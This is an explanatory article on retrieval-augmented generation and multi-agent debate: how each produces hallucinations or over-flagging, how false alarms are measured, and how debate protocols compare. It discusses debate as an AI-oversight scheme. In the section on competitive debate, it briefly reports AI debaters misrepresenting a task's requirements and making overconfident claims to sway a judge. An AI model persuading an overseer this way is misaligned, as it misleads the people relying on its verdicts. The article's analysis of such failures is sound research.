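# Retrieval-augmented generation and multi-agent debate: how each fails and whether combining them reduces hallucination and over-flagging

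## Retrieval, debate and the two kinds of mistake

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and multi-agent debate are two methods for making a large language model's output more reliable. In RAG, a search system fetches passages from a document collection, called the knowledge base, and the model uses them to answer. In multi-agent debate, several instances of a model answer the same question, read one another's arguments and revise their answers, and then a vote or a judge decides the final answer. Developers use both methods to reduce hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or that the supplied evidence does not support. They also use both in systems that check existing text, such as medical notes or reference lists. In these systems, over-flagging, which means marking correct content as wrong too often, matters as much as hallucination because users soon stop reading the warnings.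 A hybrid is a system that uses both retrieval and debate.

### One question through a retrieval system

A language model without access to documents answers from its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Its knowledge ends where its training data ends, and readers cannot trace an answer to its source. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named retrieval-augmented generation and connected a text generator to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million chunks of 100 words each.

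One of their test questions, "Who is the President of Peru?", is enough to show the steps. The question is the query, *x*. A retriever scores the chunks against *x* and returns the best few in ranked order; call this set of passages *C*. The system puts *C* and *x* together into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model *M* writes the answer *y*:

*y* = *M*(*x*, *C*)

(The 2020 design ran the generator on each passage separately and combined the results, weighted by the retriever's scores. Most later systems paste all the passages into one prompt.)

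In December 2018 the right answer was Martín Vizcarra, who had taken office that March. If *C* contains a passage that reports this, the model only has to copy the name. If *C* comes from a 2016 copy of Wikipedia, the same model will probably name the previous president, Pedro Pablo Kuczynski. Lewis and colleagues measured this effect with 82 offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the Wikipedia copy from the matching year, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders and 68% of the 2018 leaders correctly. With the copy from the other year, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders correctly. Replacing the documents therefore updates the system's answers without retraining, but outdated documents also lead to outdated answers. The system still relies partly on the model's own memory, since on a set of real search-engine questions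 it was right in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

The result depends on which passages reach *C*. Keyword search, usually with the BM25 formula, scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. Embedding search uses a neural network to turn the query and each passage into lists of numbers, then ranks passages by how close their numbers are to the query's, so "head of state" can match "president". In the 2020 experiments, embedding search did much better on the search-engine questions (44.0% exact answers against 31.8%), while keyword search did slightly better at verifying claims about named people and things (75.1% against 74.5%).

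Since each catches passages that the other misses, many systems run both and merge the two rankings. A common rule is reciprocal rank fusion, of which You, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *BLUEmed*, use a weighted version:

score(*d*) = sum over search methods *r* of *w*<sub>*r*</sub> / (*k* + rank<sub>*r*</sub>(*d*))

Here *d* is a passage, *w*<sub>*r*</sub> is the weight of a search method and *k* is a constant, often 60, that keeps the top ranks from dominating. If both weights are 1 and *k* is 60, a passage that comes first in one list and third in the other scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other scores about 0.016.

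### The same question through a debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced a procedure in which copies of a model debate without retrieved documents, usually with three agents and two rounds. Each agent first answers alone, and the answers can differ because generation involves some randomness. Suppose one agent names Vizcarra and two name Kuczynski. The program then shows each agent the answers and reasoning of the other two and asks for an updated response. The lone agent may persuade the others by pointing out that Kuczynski resigned in March 2018, or it may give way to the majority. After the last round, the program takes the most common answer or passes the whole exchange to a judge model for the final verdict.

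Debate by itself draws only on what the agents learned in training. Du and colleagues found cases in which every agent began wrong and the group still reached the right answer, which a plain vote could never do. They also found groups that settled on a wrong answer and confidently affirmed it. On average, debate raised the accuracy of the model they used, a version of GPT-3.5 from early 2023, from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 63.9% to 71.1% on multiple-choice exam questions. Each test had a hundred questions and the model is now obsolete, so these figures are weak evidence of how much debate helps today.

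Debate between AI systems is an older idea that had a different purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train systems whose work a human cannot check directly. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's win is the other's loss. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point at which the dispute ends, not every argument about Alaska and Bali.

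The scheme depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. They also say the agents need some evidence that they can reveal and cannot fake, a condition that applies directly to debates without documents. For example, two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin.

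Du and colleagues kept the exchange of arguments but dropped the training, the human judge and the contest. Their agents work towards a common answer. The word "debate" now covers both styles and much in between. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies gathered up to July 2025, which describe 151 distinct systems. The group decides in 52.3% of the systems and a judge in 39.1%. Among the 97 systems with a formal decision rule, majority vote is the most common, at 46.4%. Only 6.0% of all the systems let agents consult outside sources during the debate, so hybrids are rare.

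The survey also shows that debates are used for two different jobs. In some, agents answer a question. In others, they check something that already exists, such as a news story, a summary or a piece of code, and give a verdict on it. An answering system can hallucinate, while a checking system can pass a text that contains an error or flag a text that contains none. Some systems do both jobs, with one agent, the critic, looking for faults in another agent's output. If the critic invents a fault, that is both a hallucination and a false alarm.

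### False, or merely unsupported

"Hallucination" can mean that an answer is false or that the passages the model received don't support it, and either failure can occur without the other. In the Peru question, a model that reads a 2016 passage in December 2018 and answers "Kuczynski" is wrong, even though the passage supports its answer. If it instead answers "Vizcarra" from memory, it is right, but its answer conflicts with the passage.

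Researchers disagree about which of these to call hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for output that is inconsistent with what the model had access to. Hallucination is intrinsic when the output conflicts with the supplied text or goes beyond it, and extrinsic when the output is inconsistent with the training data. *HalluLens* treats false claims about the world as a separate problem, which it calls factuality. In one of its examples, a document puts the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris, which is true but counts as a hallucination. Under the same definition, a model whose training ended in 2023 is not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Games.

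The choice of criterion changes published numbers. RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model answers with human annotations, follows the support criterion. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) scores a RAGTruth answer as hallucinated if annotators marked even one unsupported stretch in it, and notes that a true statement can fail this test. The support criterion is right for summarizing a contract, but someone who asks who governs Peru wants the truth, and a system that scores perfectly on support can still repeat every error in its knowledge base. Here, "hallucination" covers both unsupported and false statements, and the difference matters where a result concerns only one of them.

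### Counting false alarms

Every item a checking system reads falls into one of four cells. This table shows the numbers for a hypothetical checker that reads 100 statements, 20 of which contain an error.

| | Statement contains an error | Statement is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Checker flags it | Hit: 16 | False alarm: 24 |
| Checker passes it | Miss: 4 | Correct pass: 56 |

Four measures follow from the cells:

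- Precision, the share of flags that are right: hits / (hits + false alarms) = 16/40 = 40%.
- Recall, the share of errors that the checker flags: hits / (hits + misses) = 16/20 = 80%.
- False-alarm rate, the share of correct items that the checker flags: false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes) = 24/80 = 30%.
- F1, a single score that is high only when precision and recall both are: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 53%.

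Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 72% here. A checker that never flagged anything would reach 80%, since 80 of the statements are correct.

Over-flagging shows up most directly in the false-alarm rate, but that rate means little without recall, because a checker can always improve one by letting the other get worse. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for models that screen content for harm, includes two small models that erred in opposite directions, neither of which distinguished harmful from harmless content well. Llama-3.1-8B raised false alarms on 85% of harmless content and missed 8% of harmful content, while OLMo-2-7B raised false alarms on 10% and missed 54%.

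F1 can hide this bias because it doesn't count the good items that a checker correctly passes. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models find made-up or corrupted entries in lists of academic references. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad entries but wrongly flagged 70% of the good ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 48% and wrongly flagged 5%. DeepSeek had the higher F1, at 0.727 against 0.627. But about 54% of the entries were bad, so a program that flagged every entry would score about 0.70, also ahead of Gemini. A high catch rate doesn't require so many false alarms, though. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad entries and wrongly flagged 16% of the good ones.

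Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of items that really contain an error. Test sets often contain errors in about half their items, but real collections usually have fewer. An audit that Kim and colleagues cite found fabricated references in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. If one reference in a hundred were bad, Gemini's rates would produce about ten false alarms for every bad reference caught, and DeepSeek's about seventy-six. A false-alarm rate that looks tolerable on a balanced test set can therefore make a checker useless in practice.

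Published figures also need checking because papers use the same name for different quantities. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines a "false-positive rate" as the share of a reviewer's flags that a panel judged clearly false. This is close to one minus precision, whereas the standard false-positive rate is the share of correct items that are wrongly flagged. A more structured prompt cut GPT-5.5's false flags on machine-learning papers from 12 to 9, but its rate under the paper's definition rose from about 9% to 13% because its total number of flags fell faster, from 131 to 69.

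The labels may also be wrong, or may record something other than what the judge is looking for. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) describes a test in which some answers repeated a planted falsehood and others avoided it, and a judge model looked for errors of any kind. Human reviewers examined 25 cases in which the judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. None was a clear false alarm, and in 22 the judge had found some other real error.

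### The hypothesis

The argument for combining retrieval and debate is that each supplies what the other lacks. A single model with retrieval has facts to work from, but nothing challenges its reading of them, and nothing in *y* = *M*(*x*, *C*) reveals that *C* is two years out of date. Debaters without documents challenge one another but have no outside facts to check their claims against. The most direct statement of this argument comes from You and colleagues, who built their system to find errors in clinical notes.

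This argument is plausible but could be wrong. Debaters who all read the same faulty passage may agree on its error. Retrieval can also increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1 search bibliographic databases, its recall rose from 84% to 97%, but its false-alarm rate also rose, from 41% to 48%, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. If the hypothesis holds, a hybrid should hallucinate less than a single agent with the same documents, and raise fewer false alarms than a debate-only system without missing more real errors.

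## How errors enter a single-agent retrieval system

An error can enter a single-agent retrieval system from the document collection, during the search or when the model reads the retrieved passages. Some systems add a check that compares the answer with the passages. Later steps tend to pass an error on because they work only from what the earlier ones supplied. Where an error enters also determines whether a second agent could help. An agent that reads the same passages can correct a misreading, but it has no access to a document that the search never returned.

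### The collection

Knowledge-base bias is a systematic gap or slant in the collection that carries over into the answers. The outdated copy of Wikipedia in the Peru example has a gap. A slant is harder to notice because each answer can be correct on its own.

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured gender bias with questions that offer two correct answers, a man and a woman. One question asks for a philosopher whose work had impact and offers Plato and Susanne Langer. The retrieval collection was Wikipedia profiles of historical figures, about three-quarters of them men. Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, chose the man in 54% of the 220 questions. It chose the man in 90% with one retrieved passage and in 83% with five. (These percentages are converted from the paper's bias score, which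 runs from −1, all men, to 1, all women.) The model was following its prompt when it relied on the passages.

Adding a passage also led some models to answer questions they had otherwise declined. Mistral 7B declined all 220 questions when it had no documents, but with one passage it declined fewer than 1% and chose the man about nine times out of ten.

Retrieval can also reduce a slant. Retrieving one passage from a collection with equal numbers of liberal and conservative statements lowered Llama's share of liberal answers to political questions from 86% to 65%. Retrieval moves answers towards the collection's balance, which helps if that balance is better than the model's.

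Errors can also come from unreliable publishers, because a standard search ranks passages by relevance and ignores who wrote them. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, cite a 2024 report that Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, had spread misinformation from AI-generated spam blogs. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates how reliable each source is without human fact-checkers. It answers the same questions from each source separately, treats the most common answer to each question as true, and scores each source by how often its answers match. It then weights the votes by these scores and repeats the process until the scores stabilize.

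In a test on real claims, the method rated one politician's statements 17.5% reliable, close to the 16.5% based on verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. It was less accurate for an X account that posts breaking news (66% against a true 74%), where fewer other sources had covered the same stories.

RA-RAG gives each source's vote the weight *N* × *w* − 1, where *N* is the number of sources and *w* is the source's estimated reliability. In one example, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* comes back. Three of six sources have no answer, two unreliable ones give November 2018, and a reliable one gives November 2017, which is right. A plain vote picks 2018 by two to one. Under RA-RAG, the two wrong sources, with reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, get weights of 0.56 and 0.92, or 1.48 together. The right one, with a reliability of 0.89, gets 4.34, so RA-RAG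 picks November 2017.

The weights start out equal, though, so the first round is a plain majority vote. If most sources have copied the same falsehood, the method could learn to trust those sources. Hwang and colleagues also say the method is hard to apply to specialized topics, which have few references to compare.

### The search

A search can produce a false majority even from a sound collection. Ranking by relevance doesn't penalize repetition, so five websites that carry the same news agency story can fill the top five places, and the model then treats them as five separate reports.

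Other retrieval noise, meaning passages that are irrelevant, incomplete or misleading for the question, is easier to measure. Some of the best-known evidence from products in use comes from a Stanford team's 2024 audit of commercial legal research tools, including some that claimed to be free of hallucination. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, summarize the finding as one hallucinated answer in six. That figure describes the products of two years ago. Kim and Lee used a system they built to try to find the step at which such errors arise.

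Kim and Lee took 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the government in 2023, each with an official's reply citing the relevant law. They searched 41,389 legal passages using keyword search, embedding search and a mix of both. For 52% to 56% of the questions, the first 200 results contained none of the provisions that the official had cited. Kim and Lee attribute this to citizens describing their situation in everyday words while statutes use technical terms.

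The language model received only 20 passages. The mixed search's top 20 contained on average 17% of the cited provisions. A reranker, a second model that rescores each candidate against the question, raised this to 29%. GPT-4o generally gave better answers when the ranking was better.

Kim and Lee also conclude that finding more of the relevant law among the first 200 results can make answers worse, which they treat as a reason not to give models more context. Their data support this only weakly. The effect was statistically significant in 4 of 36 tests, and chance alone would produce about two. The model also received 20 passages in every configuration, so the experiment never varied how much it had to read.

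A search can also return passages that are on topic but incomplete. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of passages as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in. A passage stating only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient. People also share names, so a search can return a passage about the wrong person.

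The passages given to the model often lack the information needed to answer the question. On HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that often require combining facts, the top five passages were sufficient for about 44% of the questions sampled. On MuSiQue, whose questions chain two to four facts together, the passages were sufficient for 45%, even though the benchmark supplies them. A model made these judgements, and it agreed with human labels in 93% of the cases that Joren and colleagues checked.

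The search model can add its own slant as well. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, trained 120 versions of a small embedding model to favour one side or the other, on gender or on politics. They connected 40 of them to six language models and found that the slant of the answers followed a straight line:

*R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + ε

*R* is the bias of the answers, *E* the bias of the top retrieved passages and *L* the bias of the language model without documents. The sensitivity *s* measures how strongly the passages move the answers, and ε is an error term. Since *L* is rarely zero, a neutral search doesn't guarantee neutral answers. Llama 3.1 405B named men and women equally often only when the search favoured women by 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. The embedding model that cancelled Llama's bias was more than 3,000 times smaller than Llama. When Kim and colleagues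 changed the mix of passages in a small collection, the answers again shifted in proportion.

For prompts with several passages, Zhao and colleagues fitted a version of the equation with a separately weighted term for each position. It explained 90% to 99% of the variation in political slant for unseen combinations, but only 40% of the variation for Gemma 2 9B on gender questions with five passages, possibly because that model often declined to answer.

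### The reading

A model can misread the right passages, and it may still answer when the passages are inadequate. Joren and colleagues separated these two cases using 115 difficult questions. Human annotators had marked the passages as sufficient for 63 of them and insufficient for 52. The models date from 2024 and are several generations old.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
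|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes when the passages contained enough information to answer the question, but it gave a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions when the passages didn't. GPT-4o's error rate was nearly the same in both conditions. Each question accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences between the models mean little.

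Giving models documents also made them decline fewer questions. The share Gemini 1.5 Pro declined fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%.

Declining every question for which the passages are insufficient would lose many right answers, because on ordinary benchmarks the stronger models correctly answered 35% to 62% of these questions. They drew some answers from training, filled in a missing link for others, and guessed right on some yes-or-no questions. Joren and colleagues had more success with a rule that combined a rating of whether the passages were sufficient with the model's confidence in its answer. The rule raised accuracy on the questions the model answered by up to 10%.

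In one experiment, training a model to say "I don't know" made it decline fewer questions and answer more of them wrongly. Researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples, changing the answer to "I don't know" in 400 where the passages were insufficient. On MuSiQue, the original model with retrieval declined 11.8% of the questions and answered 59.4% wrongly. The fine-tuned model declined 2.2% and answered 74.8% wrongly.

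Better retrieval doesn't remove the problem either. In *Disentangling Faithfulness Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mala, Gezici and Giannotti gave the same 1,200 HotpotQA questions to three small models, once with a weak search and once with a stronger one that combined two search methods and a reranker. With the stronger search, the accuracy of Qwen3 4B rose from 37.8% to 49.3%. Its hallucination rate, here the share of answers without support in the passages, also rose, from 9.3% to 16.0%, because it declined fewer questions (34.8%, down from 52.9%). About 63% of the net increase in answers were right, compared with 80% of its answers with the weak search. Llama 3.1 8B's rates moved in the same directions, but its accuracy on the questions it answered stayed at about 74%.

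The effect was worse on DROP, a set of questions that require arithmetic or comparison. The stronger search raised Qwen's accuracy there by 3.5 points, but it also raised its hallucination rate by 25 points. These models have two to eight billion parameters, and Mala and colleagues warn that larger ones may behave differently.

It is hard to tell how many errors come from reading and how many from search. Kim and Lee attribute about 72% of GPT-4o's errors on the Korean questions to misinterpretation of the law and 27% to retrieval. But GPT-4o itself assigned these causes, and its prompt contained the question and the two answers without the retrieved passages, so it couldn't tell whether a model had misread a provision or never received it. Since the search had missed every cited provision for about half of the questions, the true share of retrieval errors is probably higher than 27%.

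One kind of misreading begins with the question. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built around Llama 3.1 8B. The model first drafts an answer from memory and keeps it if its confidence is high enough. Otherwise, the system searches trusted sites on the subject, then the open web if necessary, and discards passages it grades as irrelevant. The model writes a new answer, which the system splits into single claims and scores against the remaining passages. If the score is too low after both searches, the system returns an apology instead of an answer.

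A separate model, Gemma 3 27B, compared the system's answers with plain answers from Llama on 650 questions. It preferred the plain answer in 65 cases, about 14 of which involved a false premise. When asked about Lionel Messi's second World Cup win, the system retrieved material about his 2022 victory, his only one, and confirmed that he had won a second time. It didn't compare the number of wins in the question with the number in the record. In similar cases, the system was asked who had held a post between two dates, found biographical details from nearby years, and inferred an answer that they didn't support.

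Irrelevant details in a passage misled the model in about nine of the 65 losses, and the model misread a table or list in about four. Haque and colleagues propose adding a step before the search to check whether the question's premise is valid.

### The check

A final check offers limited protection against these errors because it can only compare the answer with the material it receives. In Haque and colleagues' system, the check scores the claims against the same filtered passages that the model used to write them. The system releases a retrieved answer only if it passes, so the false answer about Messi must have passed. Most of its claims probably had support, since Messi did win the World Cup in 2022. The error was in how the answer connected that fact to the question.

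The authors report that the passages supported between 79% and 86% of the claims on four of their five benchmarks. These figures don't measure whether the claims were true.

Other automatic checks have the same limit. RA-RAG discards an answer that doesn't match its source's documents, which removes answers the model made up but keeps errors in the documents themselves. The test for sufficient context is designed not to check whether the passages are true, because a system in use has no correct answer to compare them with. The outdated passage about Peru's president therefore counts as sufficient.

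A checking model can also be inconsistent. Kim and Lee asked GPT-4o whether each generated reply matched the official's reply in both conclusion and reasoning, then repeated the comparison with the two texts in reverse order. With retrieval in use, reversing the order changed the verdict in 43% to 46% of cases for GPT-4o's own replies and in about 61% for replies by EXAONE 3.5, a Korean model. A checker this sensitive to order would flag some correct replies and pass some wrong ones regardless of what the retrieved passages contained.

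### Questions that turn on one fact

Despite these faults, retrieval greatly improves performance on questions that depend on a single fact. Joren and colleagues used FreshQA, a set of questions about current or changing facts, and kept the 452 that contain no false premise. Without documents, Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to answer all of them. With documents, it answered 89.1% correctly where the passages were sufficient and 41.2% where they weren't, or about 78% overall. This is close to a best case because people had picked the web pages by hand, which left little room for search errors.

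Retrieval also helps smaller models. It raised Mistral 7B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 32.0% to 46.6% and cut its share of wrong answers from 60.4% to 44.2%.

Haque and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with narrow facts. The judge preferred the retrieval system's answer for 83.7% of questions about who held a position at a given time and 78.0% of questions about global statistics. For general knowledge questions, which the small model could often answer without retrieval, the judge preferred the retrieval system's answer 50.0% of the time and called a tie 30% of the time. These percentages measure the judge's preference, not accuracy. The 83.7% figure also covers only 86 of 150 questions, because the team used up its search quota.

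The gain was much smaller on the Korean legal questions, which require applying a rule to a situation. GPT-4o's replies matched the official's conclusion and reasoning in 10.4% of cases without retrieval and in 12.5% to 13.8% with it. EXAONE's clearly wrong replies fell from 58.6% to between 24% and 28%, but most of the difference went into the group on which the judge contradicted itself. EXAONE also reached the official's conclusion less often with retrieval than without it.

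### What a second agent could catch

The table lists what a second agent could in principle do about each fault, assuming the agent reads carefully and says so when it disagrees.

| Fault | Second agent with the same passages | Second agent with its own search |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread or ignored a passage | Can catch it by rereading | Can catch it |
| The question has a false premise | Can catch it if a passage contradicts the premise | Can look for a contradiction |
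| The passages don't suffice | Can object that the answer doesn't follow | May find the missing passage |
| The search missed a document in the collection | Can suspect a gap but not fill it | Can find it with a different query |
| Several passages repeat one source | Can catch it if the passages show their origin | Can look for an independent source |
| The collection is slanted or out of date | Can catch it only from memory | Can catch it if it searches another collection |
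| No source contains the fact | Can argue for declining | Can argue for declining |

A slant is particularly hard for a second agent to catch because it shows only across many answers. An agent reviewing the choice of Plato over Susanne Langer would find no error, since Plato is a correct answer. It would have to see all 220 answers to notice that 90% of them named a man.

If no source contains the fact, adding agents can't supply it. The best outcome is for the group to decline to answer, and a second agent helps only if it argues for declining. Two agents with the same training may instead agree on a plausible guess, which makes the guess look better supported than it is.

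In a system that checks existing text, the same gap leads to over-flagging. Suppose a checker compared the Korean officials' replies with the passages the search returned. For more than half of the replies, it would find none of the provisions the official had cited. If it treated missing support as a sign of error, it would flag those replies even if they were all correct. GPT-5.1 made this mistake with academic references in the *HALLMARK* tests. A second agent could prevent such false alarms by finding the provision with another query, or by pointing out that an empty search doesn't prove an error.

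## Why debate without evidence flags too much or too little

Suppose two checkers read the same statements without any documents. Each catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 30% of the correct statements, and they make their mistakes independently. If one objection is enough to flag a statement, the pair catches 84% of the errors, because both checkers miss an error only 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). But the pair also wrongly flags 51% of the correct statements, because both checkers pass a correct statement only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If both checkers must object, the pair catches 36% of the errors and wrongly flags 9% of the correct statements.

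The checkers are equally good in both cases, so the difference in decision rule determines whether the pair flags too much or too little.

### When a second opinion helps

An independent second opinion adds information. A single checker could also lower its false-alarm rate to 9% by dropping 70% of its flags at random, but it would then catch only 18% of the errors, half as many as the pair. Five such independent checkers voting by majority would catch 68% of the errors and wrongly flag 16% of correct answers, which beats a single checker on both measures.

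But agents in a debate are rarely independent. They often share a backbone model or much of their training data, and they read one another's answers. This table shows how the pair performs if the second checker copies the first one's verdict in half or all of the cases.

| Second checker | One objection suffices: errors caught | One objection suffices: correct items flagged | Both must object: errors caught | Both must object: correct items flagged |
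|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 84% | 51% | 36% | 9% |
| Copies in half of the cases | 72% | 40.5% | 48% | 19.5% |
| Always copies | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |

A checker that always copies adds nothing under either rule.

Correlated errors limit real panels in the same way. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges of whether another model had answered a maths, science or general reasoning question correctly, given the reference answer. The best single judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The best of the ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61% of the time.

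They explain the tiny gain with a formula for the variance of a panel's errors:

variance = ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (*K* − 1)ρ] / *K*

Here *K* is the number of judges, ε is each judge's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With three judges, the variance is a third of a single judge's if their errors are uncorrelated, but it doesn't fall if they are perfectly correlated.

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small test that changed only the decision rule. Its system writes programs that generate new maths problems and compute the answers. A judge model then screens each answer in five trials, two with the computed answer and three with a slightly altered one, and judges each time whether the answer shown is right. On 50 test problems, requiring four correct verdicts out of five let through one bad answer and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five let through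 no bad answers but rejected 14 good ones.

### How much a message is worth

Debate differs from voting because the agents exchange arguments as well as verdicts. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, describe what those arguments can contribute. Two debaters, A and B, disagree about whether an item contains an error, and a judge decides. The judge starts from the debaters' first answers and then adds the weight of each message:

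Λ = Λ<sub>0</sub> + *l*<sub>A</sub> + *l*<sub>B</sub>

Λ<sub>0</sub> is the logarithm of the odds that the item contains an error, given the base rate and the first answers. *l*<sub>A</sub> is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for A's message, which is the probability of that message if the item contains an error divided by its probability if the item is correct. *l*<sub>B</sub> is defined the same way for B's message. If flagging a correct item is as bad as missing an error, the judge should flag the item when Λ is above zero, meaning that an error is more likely than not.

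For example, suppose the judge starts with a 20% chance of an error, or odds of 1 to 4. A points out an apparent contradiction, and such a message is three times as likely for a faulty item as for a correct one. The odds rise to 3 to 4, a 43% chance, so the judge should still pass the item. If B independently finds a second problem of the same weight, the odds become 9 to 4, or 69%, and the judge should flag it. But if B only repeats A's point, B's message adds nothing and the chance stays at 43%. A judge that counts the repetition as new evidence will flag the item anyway. (The simple sum holds only if the two messages are independent once the truth and the first answers are fixed.)

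A confident message can also provide no evidence about whether an item is faulty. If a debater is as likely to raise an objection to a correct item as to a faulty one, the objection's likelihood ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

### Debating to win and debating to agree

In competitive debate, one agent has to argue that the item contains an error and the other that it doesn't. Each agent's only goal is to persuade the judge. Chen and colleagues compare this to cheap talk, the game theory term for messages that have no direct effect on anyone's payoff. Such games have a babbling equilibrium, in which each debater sends its most persuasive message whether or not its side is right. A rational judge learns nothing about the truth from these messages and ignores them, so neither debater can gain by writing something else. The judge then makes as many mistakes as it would have made without the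 debate.

This is a worst case. Chen and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one by Khan and colleagues and one by Kenton and colleagues, which found that competitive debates can have informative outcomes. The worst-case result also assumes that a false argument is no harder to make than a true one, whereas the proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on lying being harder.

The theorem can't explain why a debate would do worse than no debate, because a rational judge could always ignore the messages. A debate can do worse only if the judge gives empty arguments too much weight. In transcripts of competitive debates, Chen and colleagues found debaters misrepresenting the task's requirements and making overconfident claims, such as calling a response "fundamentally flawed".

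Consensus-seeking debate, such as the procedure of Du and colleagues, has a different weakness, because it can hide useful disagreements from the judge. Chen and colleagues model it as a filter that keeps only the points on which both agents agree. A filter can't add information, so a rational judge does at least as well with the full exchange, and better if the discarded disagreements would sometimes have changed its verdict. For example, if one agent notices that a maths problem lacks a number it needs but drops the point to reach agreement, the judge never learns about the missing number. In the transcripts, the consensus-seeking agents often repeated each other almost word for word.

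Chen and colleagues propose a third protocol, ColMAD (collaborative multi-agent debate). Each model first answers alone, and if the two answers match, that answer stands without a debate. Otherwise, each model defends its answer but is also prompted to add points the other missed, accept valid objections, name a possible weakness in its own argument and state its confidence. A program checks whether the models' quotations match the source text exactly. The judge then reads the whole exchange.

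They derive from this model that collaborative debate does at least as well as consensus-seeking debate, which does at least as well as competitive debate. Part of this result follows from how they define the three types. They score competitive debate by its worst equilibrium and the other two by their best. They also define collaborative debaters as agents that aim to inform the judge, but in practice a prompt can only ask a model to do so.

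### What happened to recall and false alarms

Chen and colleagues tested the protocols on ReaLMistake, a benchmark of model responses that people labelled correct or faulty. Its GPT-4 portion has 140 responses for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets given requirements, checking claims against a supplied text, and deciding whether a question is answerable. About 62% of the responses contain an error.

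Their main measure is F2, a version of F1 that favours recall:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The score runs from 0 to 100 and penalizes a missed error four times as heavily as a false alarm. GPT-4o-mini alone averaged 82.2 across the three tasks. When it debated DeepSeek-R1 competitively and also served as the judge, the average fell to 24.9. With the same pair, the consensus protocol scored 79.2 and the collaborative protocol scored 82.1.

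F2 alone doesn't show how many correct responses each system flagged, but that number can be calculated from the F1 and F2 scores and the number of faulty responses. The counts below are for the maths task, which had 87 faulty responses and 53 correct ones.

| System | Errors caught (of 87) | Correct items flagged (of 53) | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that flags everything | 87 | 53 | 89.1 |
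| GPT-4o-mini alone | 85 | 44 | 89.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 74 | 15 | 84.7 |
| Both models, competitive | 30 | 4 | 39.3 |
| Both models, consensus-seeking | 83 | 29 | 90.2 |
| Both models, collaborative | 84 | 32 | 90.5 |

Working alone and without outside evidence, GPT-4o-mini flagged almost everything, including 83% of the correct responses. When it judged a competitive debate, still without outside evidence, it flagged only 8% of the correct responses but missed about two-thirds of the errors.

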